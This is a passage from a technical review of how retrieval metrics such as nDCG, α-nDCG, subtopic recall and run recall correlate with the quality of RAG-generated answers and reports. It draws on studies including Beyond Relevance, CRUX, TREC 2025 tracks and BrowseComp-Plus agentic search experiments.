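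These signals are only rough substitutes for precision and recall, so the results do not show how well P@K or R@K would have predicted the outcome. Still, the outcome for a single question was hard to predict even though the retrievers differed clearly on average. In the same experiment, the average answer score was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 with BM25 and a reranker, and 0.48 with the dense retriever E5.

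Circularity can also arise when a metric relies on the reference answer. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) compares automatic metrics with average human ratings. One retrieval metric, "claim recall" from the RAGChecker toolkit, had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with the ratings. Some retrieval metrics correlated more strongly with the ratings than with actual recall. The study concludes that measuring document relevance alone could not plausibly explain such a strong result. Such a metric may be useful for predicting ratings, but an increase in it may not come from better retrieval.

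Teams that use generator-made labels also have to redo them when they change generators, whereas human labels remain valid. UDCG also requires the probability that the model refuses, which many commercial models do not provide.

### Longer answers and the choice of K

In *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) tested whether metrics that leave out the total number of relevant documents can still predict response quality.

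Their usual benchmark was F, a weighted average of precision and recall, of which F1 is the equally weighted case. Their alternative, T, needs only the number of relevant documents in the top K, written here as n:

T = (1 − α) × n − α × (K − n) ÷ K

The first part raises the score for each relevant document, and the second subtracts the share of the list that is irrelevant. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts. With α = 0.5, the massage list scores 1.3 at K = 5 and 1.75 at K = 8. Like precision and recall, F and T can rank retrievers differently only when a study combines queries with different numbers of relevant documents or different values of K, as this one did.

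The team built a test set from MS MARCO search queries, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and abstracts of scientific papers. For the abstracts, each query was the name of a research field, and the irrelevant documents were abstracts from a related field. Each query had 2 to 15 relevant documents. Four small embedding models ranked the candidates, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a response from the top K. It also wrote an ideal response from all the relevant documents, then graded the first response against the ideal one from 1 to 5. On 96 samples, its grades agreed with those of the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

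The table gives Spearman correlations between the best of the three metrics (F, T or nDCG) and the grade. Each range covers the four embedding models.

| Dataset | K below the number of relevant documents | K 1–2 times that number | K 3–4 times | K 7 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.34–0.39 | 0.45–0.53 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.42–0.49 |
| HotpotQA | 0.25–0.30 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.31–0.52 |
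| MS MARCO | 0.51–0.57 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Natural Questions | – | 0.52–0.59 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.24–0.30 |

Every correlation in the study fell between 0.22 and 0.60. These figures are optimistic because Schwartz and colleagues tried 702 values of α and kept the one with the highest correlation for each group of results, whereas a team would have to choose α in advance. On MS MARCO and Natural Questions, the correlation was lowest at large K, probably because a list several times longer than necessary usually contains every relevant document, so the retrieval scores hardly vary and can't predict much.

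T did better than F on most groups of scientific abstracts and HotpotQA sentences, and F did better on MS MARCO. Overall, T performed about as well as F but, unlike F, did not use the total number of relevant documents, which makes it useful for a team with a changing collection. nDCG usually did worse than F, but it did better on the scientific abstracts when K was large. The researchers suggest that the order of documents matters more when they are difficult and the prompt contains many irrelevant ones.

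The best K also depended on the type of text. For scientific abstracts, it was close to the number of relevant documents, as Giorgi and colleagues advise for summaries. For MS MARCO it was higher, and for HotpotQA and Natural Questions the responses kept improving as K grew throughout the tested range. Schwartz and colleagues explain that the model ignores irrelevant passages more easily when the text is simple, so the benefit of finding another relevant document outweighs the harm from the irrelevant ones.

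The grading may exaggerate this benefit. The scale measured how much of the ideal response's relevant information the new response contained, from "substantially less" to "all", and the instructions did not mention false or irrelevant additions. A response that included every relevant point but repeated a distractor's error could still score a 5, which favours a large K.

### Text that does not reach the generator

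Correlations can also be low because the generator never receives part of what the retriever found. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, studied systems that select snippets from retrieved documents to fit a fixed budget. Bala compared recall at 5 with answer-in-context, a simpler check of whether the reference answer appears word for word in the text given to the model.

On 500 HotpotQA questions with a budget of 160 tokens, the answer score had a correlation of 0.31 with recall at 5 and 0.50 with answer-in-context. Even when the top five documents included all the relevant ones, the selection step dropped the exact answer in 27% of cases. The average answer score was 0.61 when the exact answer was kept and 0.20 when it was dropped. Bala notes that in some of the 27%, the selected text still contained a paraphrase of the answer.

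Checking whether the text contains the answer nearly restates the task, since a model that copies its answer from the text can hardly succeed if the answer is missing. Bala replies that the check still adds information beyond recall. On a related dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, a different selection method included more of the relevant documents but did not keep the answer more often, and the answer score did not improve.

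Current models accept far more text than a 160-token limit allows, so this problem is much less common in ordinary systems. It is more relevant to pipelines that shorten or compress documents before the model writes, where a team should score the text in the prompt as well as the retrieved list.

Answer-in-context does not work for long outputs. In ExpertQA, a dataset of long free-form answers, the reference answer never appeared word for word in the documents, so every question scored zero. Bala's looser version, which measures how many of the reference answer's words appear close together in the text, had a correlation of 0.32 with the answer score. But a long answer may include several points from different documents, and no single stretch of text will contain them all. Coverage metrics, which studies of long reports use, count those points separately.

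## Correlation studies on long reports

A long report draws many nuggets from several documents, so a retrieval score for this task should depend on how many different nuggets the retrieved documents contain. Subtopic recall and α-nDCG both work this way, but they need labels for which nuggets each document contains, whereas precision and recall need only one judgement per document.

### Two coverage metrics

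Subtopic recall is the nugget coverage of the retrieved list:

subtopic recall at K = nuggets that appear in at least one of the top K documents ÷ all nuggets for the query

α-nDCG comes from the 2008 paper by Clarke and colleagues that contains the cruise-line example. It changes the credit that a document earns in nDCG. The document at rank r earns

gain(r) = sum over its nuggets of (1 − α)^(number of higher-ranked documents with the same nugget)

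With the common setting α = 0.5, a nugget is worth 1 the first time it appears, 0.5 the second time and 0.25 the third. The discount for lower ranks and the scaling are the same as in nDCG.

Suppose a query has five nuggets, A to E, and the collection has six relevant documents. One contains both A and B, and the other five contain one nugget each. Three retrievers return these lists of five:

| List | Nuggets in each document, by rank | Discounted gain | α-nDCG | Subtopic recall |
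|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | AB, A, C, B, D | 3.42 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| M | AB, C, D, A, B | 3.54 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| N | A, B, C, D, E | 2.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The gains in list L are 2, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, which give a discounted gain of 3.42. The best ranking starts with AB, C, D and E and has a discounted gain of 3.755, so L scores 3.42 ÷ 3.755 = 0.91. All three lists have a precision at 5 of 1, a recall of 0.83 and an nDCG of 1 with yes-or-no labels, so the usual metrics cannot distinguish them.

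The two coverage metrics can also rank lists differently. List N is the only one that includes every nugget, but it has the lowest α-nDCG because its first document contains one nugget instead of two. A generator that reads all five documents could write the most complete report from N. α-nDCG would be the better predictor if the generator relied mainly on the first few documents.

### Fifteen retrieval stacks and four pipelines

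*Beyond Relevance* (Samuel and colleagues), the largest test of these metrics, uses two TREC collections from 2024 to compare retrieval scores with the nugget coverage of the finished reports. NeuCLIR has 19 detailed report requests and more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The RAG track has 55 shorter questions, such as why trade-offs matter to the success of a business, and a single document can often answer one.

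The team built 15 retrieval stacks from five first-stage retrievers: BM25, a learned keyword-style retriever, a dense retriever, PLAID-X (which compares embeddings of individual words) and a fusion of the last three. They used each one alone, with the Qwen3-8B reranker and with the Rank1-7B reranker. Each stack then supplied documents to four pipelines, all running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a budget of 50 documents:

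- **GPT Researcher, one query,** searches once with the original request.
- **GPT Researcher, three queries,** adds two queries that the model writes.
- **Bullet List** has the model write ten queries, takes five documents for each, extracts facts and groups them.
- **LangGraph** searches repeatedly to fill gaps in what it has found. The team ran it only on NeuCLIR because of its cost.

Auto-ARGUE measured nugget coverage by having a language model check each report against a list of questions and answers. A nugget counted only if the report cited a document that contained it.

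The RAG track had no record of which documents contain which nuggets, so Samuel and colleagues used a Llama model to label them. Compared with human relevance judgements, the labels had 69% precision and 90% recall. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model family to label documents and write reports could be circular.

The retrieval scores also cover a slightly different set of results from the one the generator received. The team calculated them on the top 20 results for the original request, but the single-query pipeline used 50 results, and the other pipelines partly used their own queries.

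### Scores for individual requests

The topic-level analysis pools every combination of request and retrieval stack, which gives 285 pairs on NeuCLIR. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each retrieval score and the report's nugget coverage.

| Retrieval score at 20 | NeuCLIR: one query | NeuCLIR: three queries | NeuCLIR: Bullet List | NeuCLIR: LangGraph | RAG: one query | RAG: three queries | RAG: Bullet List |
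|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Subtopic recall | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| nDCG, nugget labels | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| nDCG, relevance labels | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

On NeuCLIR, α-nDCG correlated modestly with report coverage, and relevance-based nDCG barely did. On the RAG track, α-nDCG did only slightly better than relevance-based nDCG, which did better than nDCG with nugget labels. Samuel and colleagues suggest that one very relevant document is often enough for the track's shorter questions. Even at the highest correlation, 0.56, α-nDCG accounts for less than a third of the variation in coverage.

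The coverage metrics have an advantage partly because they use the same list of nuggets as the report score, so a request whose nuggets are rare or oddly chosen lowers both. Relevance-based nDCG does not use that list. Pooling all the requests also mixes differences between requests with differences between retrievers. Comparing the 15 stacks within each request, then averaging the 19 results, would have removed this effect, but the team did not report this.

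### Scores for whole retrieval stacks

The system-level analysis first averages each stack's scores over all requests. Each correlation therefore rests on 15 points.

| Retrieval score at 20 | NeuCLIR: one query | NeuCLIR: three queries | NeuCLIR: Bullet List | NeuCLIR: LangGraph | RAG: one query | RAG: three queries | RAG: Bullet List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
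| Subtopic recall | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| nDCG, nugget labels | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| nDCG, relevance labels | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Relevance-based nDCG, which failed on individual NeuCLIR requests, correlates at 0.85 with the coverage of the single-query pipeline here. Averaging probably explains the change. Every stack answers the same 19 requests, so differences in difficulty between requests cancel out, and the differences that remain reflect the general quality of the retriever.

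Samuel and colleagues conclude that coverage metrics substantially outperform relevance metrics on NeuCLIR. Their system-level figures support this for Bullet List but not for the two versions of GPT Researcher. Relevance-based nDCG matches or beats α-nDCG in five of the seven columns.

The correlation also weakens as the pipeline does more of its own searching, from 0.81 with one query to 0.29 with LangGraph. On the RAG track, however, Bullet List has the highest correlations even though it writes ten queries. Samuel and colleagues think its extra queries mostly rephrase the track's short questions, so the quality of the retriever still matters.

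With only fifteen data points, the correlations are very uncertain. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.49, and about 0.51 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.81. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the stacks share retrievers and rerankers and so are not independent.

Scores from one collection predicted coverage on the other about as well as scores from the same collection did. The stacks' relevance-based nDCG on the RAG track had a correlation of 0.90 with the single-query pipeline's coverage on NeuCLIR, higher than the correlation for any score from NeuCLIR itself. This is encouraging for teams that have to rely on public benchmarks, but it also suggests that the correlations mainly separate generally weak retrievers from generally strong ones.

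As a check, the team rescored the NeuCLIR reports with MiRAGE, an evaluator whose recall score credits a nugget even without a suitable citation. By this score, the single-query pipeline's coverage had a correlation of 0.68 with α-nDCG and 0.69 with relevance-based nDCG, compared with 0.21 and 0.14 for LangGraph.

### Choosing a retriever by its score

Samuel and colleagues conclude that nugget-based retrieval metrics "reliably predict" output quality. A team would use such a metric to choose among stacks, and we can use the published scores to check how well that would have worked. The table below, calculated from those scores, gives the report coverage of the stack with the highest α-nDCG, the stack with the highest relevance-based nDCG, the average stack and the best stack.

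| Collection and pipeline | Highest α-nDCG | Highest relevance nDCG | Average of 15 stacks | Best of 15 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR, one query | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.557 | 0.611 |
| NeuCLIR, three queries | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.561 | 0.599 |
| NeuCLIR, Bullet List | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.598 | 0.639 |
| NeuCLIR, LangGraph | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.574 |
| RAG, one query | 0.557 | 0.582 | 0.562 | 0.608 |
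| RAG, three queries | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.559 | 0.620 |
| RAG, Bullet List | 0.652 | 0.662 | 0.640 | 0.664 |

On NeuCLIR, the learned keyword-style retriever with the Qwen reranker had the best score on all four retrieval metrics. It came tenth out of 15 on report coverage in the single-query pipeline, where the correlation was strongest. On the RAG track, the stack with the highest α-nDCG came eleventh in the same pipeline, slightly below the average. Over all seven rows, choosing by α-nDCG gained about 0.01 in coverage over the average stack, and choosing by relevance-based nDCG gained about 0.02. The largest possible gain was 0.04.

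The last figure overstates what a perfect metric could achieve, because the best of 15 noisy results is partly due to luck. The team ran each combination once, so the size of the noise is unknown.

The metrics were more useful for ruling out a poor retriever than for choosing among better ones. In all seven rows, the stack with the highest α-nDCG gave better coverage than BM25 alone, by 0.06 on average. Most of the strong correlation comes from such gaps between weak and strong retrievers. Leaving out the three stacks with the lowest α-nDCG (BM25 alone, PLAID-X alone and BM25 with Rank1) lowers the correlation for the single-query pipeline on NeuCLIR from 0.81 to 0.09, so α-nDCG was almost no help in choosing among the other 12.

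In the abstract of an April 2026 draft, Samuel and colleagues called the correlations strong. In the published abstract, they changed this to "consistent positive correlations", which fits the figures better.

### An unexplained drop

In the study's largest inversion, on the RAG track, retrieval scores rose while coverage fell. Adding the Qwen reranker to BM25 raised relevance-based nDCG from 0.263 to 0.410, α-nDCG from 0.450 to 0.633 and subtopic recall from 0.708 to 0.819, but the coverage of the three-query pipeline fell by almost half, from 0.512 to 0.263.

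A real effect of this size seems unlikely. The same change of retriever slightly raised the scores of the other two pipelines, from 0.496 to 0.510 with one query and from 0.602 to 0.618 with Bullet List. BM25 with the other reranker reached 0.548 in the three-query pipeline. Samuel and colleagues cite the low figure as an example of how noisy end-to-end evaluation is, but they do not explain it.

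The 0.263 could have come from a failed run or from a copying error, since BM25's relevance-based nDCG on that collection is also 0.263. A copying error would have to be in the analyzed data and not just the printed table, because the published correlation of 0.40 between α-nDCG and coverage for this pipeline can be reproduced only with the 0.263 included. Without that stack, one of 15, the correlation rises to 0.70, and the correlation for relevance-based nDCG rises from 0.51 to 0.78.

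### Reports from videos

Samuel and colleagues also tested WikiVideo, a collection of 109,000 videos with 57 topics about major events. A model that processes video wrote an article from the top ten results of each of ten retrieval stacks. Stacks with better retrieval, measured by α-nDCG, tended to yield articles with lower coverage (system-level correlation −0.58) but higher factual precision (0.65), the share of an article's claims that are correct.

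The reranker raised α-nDCG for all five first-stage retrievers. Factual precision rose for four of them, for example from 81.5 to 91.9 with the image-text model CLIP. Coverage fell for four of the five, by 1.4 to 2.6 points.

The team's explanation is that the events date from 2015 to 2023, so the model almost certainly learned about them in training and used the videos mainly for verification. Its coverage was 86.6 to 90.9 with every stack, which left little for a retriever to improve. With only ten stacks, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.58 runs from about −0.89 to 0.08, so the data are also consistent with no relationship. Samuel and colleagues conclude from the correlation with factual precision that the findings extend to video, but the result for coverage, which the rest of the study measures, does not support that conclusion.

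### Sub-questions from human summaries

Ju and colleagues tested coverage metrics under tighter control with CRUX, their framework of sub-questions drawn from human-written news summaries. A passage counts as answering a sub-question if a Llama model rates it 3 or more out of 5. The coverage of a list of retrieved passages is the share of sub-questions that at least one passage answers, which is subtopic recall with the sub-questions as subtopics. The researchers score the finished report the same way.

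The team ran 21 retrieval pipelines on 50 queries from DUC and 100 from Multi-News, and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write the reports. The table shows the Kendall correlation between each retrieval score and report coverage across the pipelines. "Ideal K" is the number of passages in a small set that answers every sub-question, and it varies by query.

| Dataset | K | List coverage | α-nDCG | Recall | MAP | nDCG |
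|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC | Ideal K | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| DUC | 10 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DUC | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Multi-News | Ideal K | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Multi-News | 10 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Multi-News | 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

At the ideal K, the coverage metrics were clearly better than the relevance metrics. The ideal K is unavailable in a real system, however, and with a fixed K of 10 or 20 the advantage mostly disappeared. At K = 20, nDCG did as well as α-nDCG on both datasets, and list coverage did worse than recall on DUC.

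In a separate test on DUC, the team built 48 lists by drawing ten passages at random from the top 50 results of three retrievers. Report coverage had a correlation of 0.68 with list coverage and 0.67 with α-nDCG, compared with 0.56 to 0.58 for recall, MAP and nDCG. Those last three metrics were also closely correlated with one another, at 0.84 to 0.91, so reporting all of them adds little.

All the relevance metrics correlated positively with report coverage, whereas the topic-level correlations on NeuCLIR were near zero. The results differ partly because the positive correlations compare pipelines, not individual requests. They may also be somewhat inflated, because a language model wrote the sub-questions and judged both the passages and the reports. To check the model's judgments, three people assessed 30 reports on ten queries. Their coverage scores had a correlation of at least 0.8 with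 the model's, although they agreed with one another only moderately.

CRUX also found that maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a reranking method that promotes diversity by penalising passages that resemble the ones already chosen, lowered report coverage in five of the six combinations of dataset and retriever. With Contriever on DUC, it cut the share of sub-questions answered by the passages from 52.1% to 42.7%, and the share answered by the reports from 41.7% to 33.8%. RankFirst, a language-model reranker that ranks only by relevance, raised the original figures to 53.8% and 44.6%. Passages that differ from each other may be less relevant, so a team that wants coverage should measure it directly.

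### Reports in the TREC 2025 tracks

Two TREC tracks in 2025 used human assessors and scored both ranked lists and finished reports, so the two sets of scores can be compared. The RAGTIME track asked for English reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors marked useful facts in the documents and turned them into nuggets, 16 per request on average. People then matched these nuggets to the short reports. As in *Beyond Relevance*, a nugget counted only if the report's citations supported it.

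One Johns Hopkins team submitted several reports that differed mainly in the reranker. According to TREC's *hltime-lg.qwen* (2025), a description of one of these runs, the first stage fused three retrievers, and a LangGraph pipeline with Llama 3.3 70B wrote the report. The team also entered ranked lists in the track's retrieval task. The names of the runs suggest six pairs:

| Ranked list | nDCG@20 | MAP | R@1000 | Coverage, human | Coverage, Auto-ARGUE |
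|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Jina rerankers | 0.661 | 0.454 | 0.610 | 0.173 | 0.446 |
| Qwen reranker | 0.650 | 0.451 | 0.610 | 0.152 | 0.461 |
| Llama list reranker | 0.624 | 0.378 | 0.481 | 0.154 | 0.448 |
| Searcher reranker | 0.622 | 0.351 | 0.478 | 0.192 | 0.451 |
| Fused list, second version | 0.607 | 0.459 | 0.801 | 0.169 | 0.452 |
| Fused list, no reranker | 0.602 | 0.449 | 0.796 | 0.164 | 0.444 |

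The Searcher list had the lowest MAP and recall of the six lists, but its report had the highest coverage by human judgement. Across the six pairs of lists and reports, the correlation between nDCG and human-judged coverage is −0.11. The differences are small, since 0.04 in coverage is less than one nugget per report. The pipeline also wrote its own queries, so it did not work from exactly the lists the retrieval task scored. The results fit the weak relationship Samuel and colleagues found for LangGraph.

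Another run reranked documents by how well they answered sub-questions, according to TREC's *hltime-lg.crux* (2025). Its human-judged coverage was 0.183, the second highest among the team's eight runs with reports written by Llama and just ahead of a run with the Jina reranker at 0.181. This is at most slight evidence that reranking for coverage helps.

In another run, GPT-5 drafted the final report (TREC, *hltime-gpt5.searcher*, 2025). Its coverage score from Auto-ARGUE was higher than that of the Llama version with the same reranker (0.500 against 0.451), but its score from human assessors was lower (0.176 against 0.192). Across all runs, the Kendall correlation between human and Auto-ARGUE coverage scores was 0.55. Lawrie and colleagues note that a language model filled in 7,961 of the 25,032 citation judgements behind the human scores because of an error in assigning the work. Samuel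 and colleagues relied on Auto-ARGUE for their main results, so scoring errors may have hidden some of the relationship between retrieval and report quality.

The RAG track shows a similar pattern with more teams. Upadhyay and colleagues do not link ranked lists to reports, but the run names again suggest which ones belong together. In the table, the "Vital nuggets" column gives the track's strict nugget score, for which people edited the nuggets and a model matched them to the reports. In the last column, a part of the request counts as covered if the report fully supports at least one of its nuggets. All figures are averages over 22 requests.

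| Group and run | nDCG@30 | R@100 | Vital nuggets | Parts of the request covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLTCOE, Searcher reranker | 0.657 | 0.225 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| HLTCOE, no reranker | 0.646 | 0.235 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| HLTCOE, Qwen reranker | 0.624 | 0.220 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| HLTCOE, Jina reranker | 0.536 | 0.209 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| MITLL, full system | 0.625 | 0.221 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| MITLL, no query splitting | 0.611 | 0.211 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
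| MITLL, no reranker | 0.605 | 0.214 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| MITLL, neither | 0.596 | 0.211 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| WaterlooClarke, combined | 0.519 | 0.146 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| WaterlooClarke, nuggetizer | 0.486 | 0.148 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| WaterlooClarke, auto-selected | 0.460 | 0.136 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| WaterlooClarke, garag | 0.453 | 0.137 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| WaterlooClarke, auto-plan | 0.376 | 0.102 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

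Comparing groups by their retrieval scores would be very misleading. The four HLTCOE reports had some of the best ranked lists but the lowest nugget scores, while WaterlooClarke had much weaker lists and wrote better reports. With the Searcher reranker, an HLTCOE run using GPT-5 scored 0.47 on vital nuggets, compared with 0.28 for the run in the table. The writing model and the pipeline therefore made far more difference than the reranker, at least by this partly automatic score.

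Among runs from the same group, the evidence is mixed. MITLL's run with the weakest retrieved list also had the weakest report on both measures, and its run with the strongest list had the widest coverage of the request. WaterlooClarke's run with the highest recall had the lowest nugget score, although its runs probably also differed in how they generated the report.

Recall at 100 was low for every run in the track, at most 0.235. Such broad requests probably have far more than 100 relevant passages each, which would keep the recall of any list of 100 well below 1. MITLL's full system still covered 79% of the parts of the request with a recall of 0.22.

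## Systems that search repeatedly

Samuel and colleagues found that the link between retrieval scores and report coverage was weakest for the pipeline that searched repeatedly. By 2026 many generators work this way. In these systems, which researchers call agents, a language model writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses 14.44 million search requests from agents in 3.97 million sessions, or about 3.6 requests per session.

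The weak link between retrieval metrics and summary quality has two possible explanations. An agent that gets poor results can try another query, so it may make up for a weak retriever. Or the retriever may matter as much as ever, and the weak link may arise because P@K and R@K are measured on the results for the user's question instead of the results for the agent's own queries.

### Scoring a whole run

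In a system that searches once, the generator reads the top K documents for the user's question, so P@K and R@K describe its input. An agent writes its own queries. For a long question about a football match, it might start with `"61,880" football attendance`. It reads the top few results, writes a new query based on them, and repeats this, often for 20 or more searches on a hard question. The list for the original question may never reach the model, and the useful documents come from many short lists. Two retrievers tested on the same question soon receive different queries because their first results differ.

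*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures recall for both a single search and repeated searches. For each question, it labels as evidence the documents that support a step towards the answer. With the full question as the query, BM25 found 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top 5 results and 13.7% in its top 1,000. When GPT-5 wrote the queries, BM25 found 61.7% of them over about 23 searches of five results each.

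Run recall measures what the agent found in total:

run recall = evidence documents returned by any search in the run ÷ all evidence documents

Recall can also be tracked search by search. Suppose a question has four evidence documents, A to D, and the agent searches four times with K = 5:

| Search | Evidence in the top 5 | P@5 | R@5 | New evidence | Run recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
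| 1 | A | 0.2 | 0.25 | A | 0.25 |
| 2 | A, B | 0.4 | 0.50 | B | 0.50 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 0 | none | 0.50 |
| 4 | C | 0.2 | 0.25 | C | 0.75 |

The average R@5 is 0.25, but the run recall is 0.75. A third measure is the number of searches, which a better retriever may reduce without changing the answer.

Recall over an agent's whole run has the same weakness as recall with a large K, because the agent can raise it by searching more. It also counts documents that the agent found and then ignored. *Harness-1* (2026) therefore reports it separately from recall for the agent's final selection of documents. Most evaluations report neither and, according to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), rely mainly on final-answer scores, which do not show how the system searched.

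### Swapping the retriever under a fixed agent

BrowseComp-Plus lets researchers change the retriever and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 very hard questions with short answers. OpenAI's o3 model looked for web pages that support each answer, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking and completing this evidence. The 830 questions that passed have an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer. The team also added hard negatives, related pages that do not support the answer, by having GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collecting the Google results. The collection has 100,195 documents, and each search returns the first 512 tokens of the top five documents.

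Each cell below gives accuracy (%), run recall (%) and the average number of searches.

| Agent | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 / 61.7 / 23.2 | 70.1 / 79.0 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 / 56.6 / 25.9 | 63.5 / 73.2 / 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7 / 35.5 / 19.5 | 42.9 / 52.6 / 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 / 16.4 / 10.4 | 35.4 / 36.9 / 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 / 23.0 / 11.2 | 36.1 / 50.8 / 10.2 |

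Every agent in the table found more evidence, answered more questions correctly and searched less with the dense retriever than with BM25. Repeated searching narrowed the relative gap in recall. On the original question, the dense retriever's R@5 was 12 times BM25's (14.5% against 1.2%), but over a GPT-5 run its recall was only 1.3 times as high.

The old metric, R@5 on the original question, correctly predicted which retrievers would give higher accuracy for agents that barely searched. Qwen3-32B and Search-R1 made fewer than two searches per question, and for both, ranking five retrievers by the agent's accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by R@5. But neither agent answered more than 10.4% of the questions correctly.

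To measure how much retrieval limited the agents, the team gave two models all the labelled evidence. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%, compared with 35.4% and 10.4% when they had to search with the dense retriever. Supplying the evidence also removes the need to plan and write queries, so the retriever does not account for the whole difference.

### When a keyword retriever does better

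BM25's poor results came largely from its settings. k1 controls how much each repetition of a word adds to a document's score, and b controls the penalty for long documents. The default values suit short passages, but the documents in BrowseComp-Plus average about 7,800 tokens. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested five retrievers on the original documents and on the same text split into passages of at most 250 words. The agent in the table is gpt-oss-20b, and each cell gives run recall and accuracy.

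| Retriever | Documents, first 512 tokens shown | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, default settings | 0.366 / 0.259 | 0.616 / 0.572 |
| BM25, tuned settings | 0.647 / 0.506 | – |
| ColBERTv2 (compares word embeddings) | 0.633 / 0.481 | 0.552 / 0.521 |
| SPLADE-v3 (learned keywords) | 0.628 / 0.476 | 0.545 / 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (dense) | 0.570 / 0.421 | 0.470 / 0.417 |
| RepLLaMA (dense) | 0.514 / 0.363 | 0.449 / 0.406 |

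Meng and colleagues warn that they tuned BM25 on the test questions. This does not affect the passage results, where BM25 used its default settings and still had the best recall and accuracy. With a second agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, BM25 beat both dense retrievers on passages but was slightly less accurate than SPLADE-v3 and ColBERTv2.

The tuning also shows that traditional retrieval metrics can still be useful. The team chose the BM25 settings using R@5 and nDCG@10 on the full original questions, and these settings nearly doubled the agent's accuracy.

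Run recall can also fail to predict accuracy. With SPLADE-v3, run recall was lower for passages than for documents (0.545 against 0.628), but the agent was more accurate with passages. The labels cover whole documents, so a retrieved document counts fully toward run recall even if the relevant part comes after the 512 tokens the agent sees. Passages also use less of the agent's memory. With SPLADE-v3, gpt-oss-20b finished 98% of its runs on passages and 82% on documents.

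Meng and colleagues attribute BM25's advantage to how agents write queries. Many queries contain keywords, numbers and quoted phrases, whereas most of the neural retrievers were trained on natural questions. To test this explanation, they had a language model rewrite each query as a question, using the agent's latest reasoning as context. For example, the query "61,880" football attendance became a question about which match had that attendance. Accuracy rose from 0.417 to 0.459 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and from 0.516 to 0.557 with SPLADE-v3, but fell from 0.572 to 0.557 with BM25.

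In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an even larger advantage for BM25 in a collection of about 200,000 scientific papers. Their agent, DR Tulu, had to identify one paper from clues about its metadata, figures and references. With ten results per search, it succeeded on 81.2% of the questions with BM25, 63.0% with the dense retriever gte-Qwen and 49.3% with ReasonIR, a dense retriever trained for questions that require reasoning. The team also attributes the gap to keyword-style queries. However, Search-R1 wrote natural-language queries and still succeeded twice as often with BM25 as with gte-Qwen (35.0% against 17.5%), so phrasing can't fully explain the gap. The papers were long, and their dense embeddings may have lost details that BM25 could match exactly.

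The size of the collection also affects accuracy. When Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million other web documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25 and fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the dense retriever. *CORE* (2026) uses a much larger version of BrowseComp-Plus, with 553 million documents.

### How far the agent can compensate

Most evidence suggests that retrieval still limits the agent on questions with short answers. Meng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on passages with 30 combinations of retriever, reranker and reranking depth. In their published figures, run recall and accuracy have a correlation of 0.99. Reranking BM25's top 50 passages raised run recall from 0.616 to 0.716 and accuracy from 0.572 to 0.689, and reduced searches from 31 to 28.

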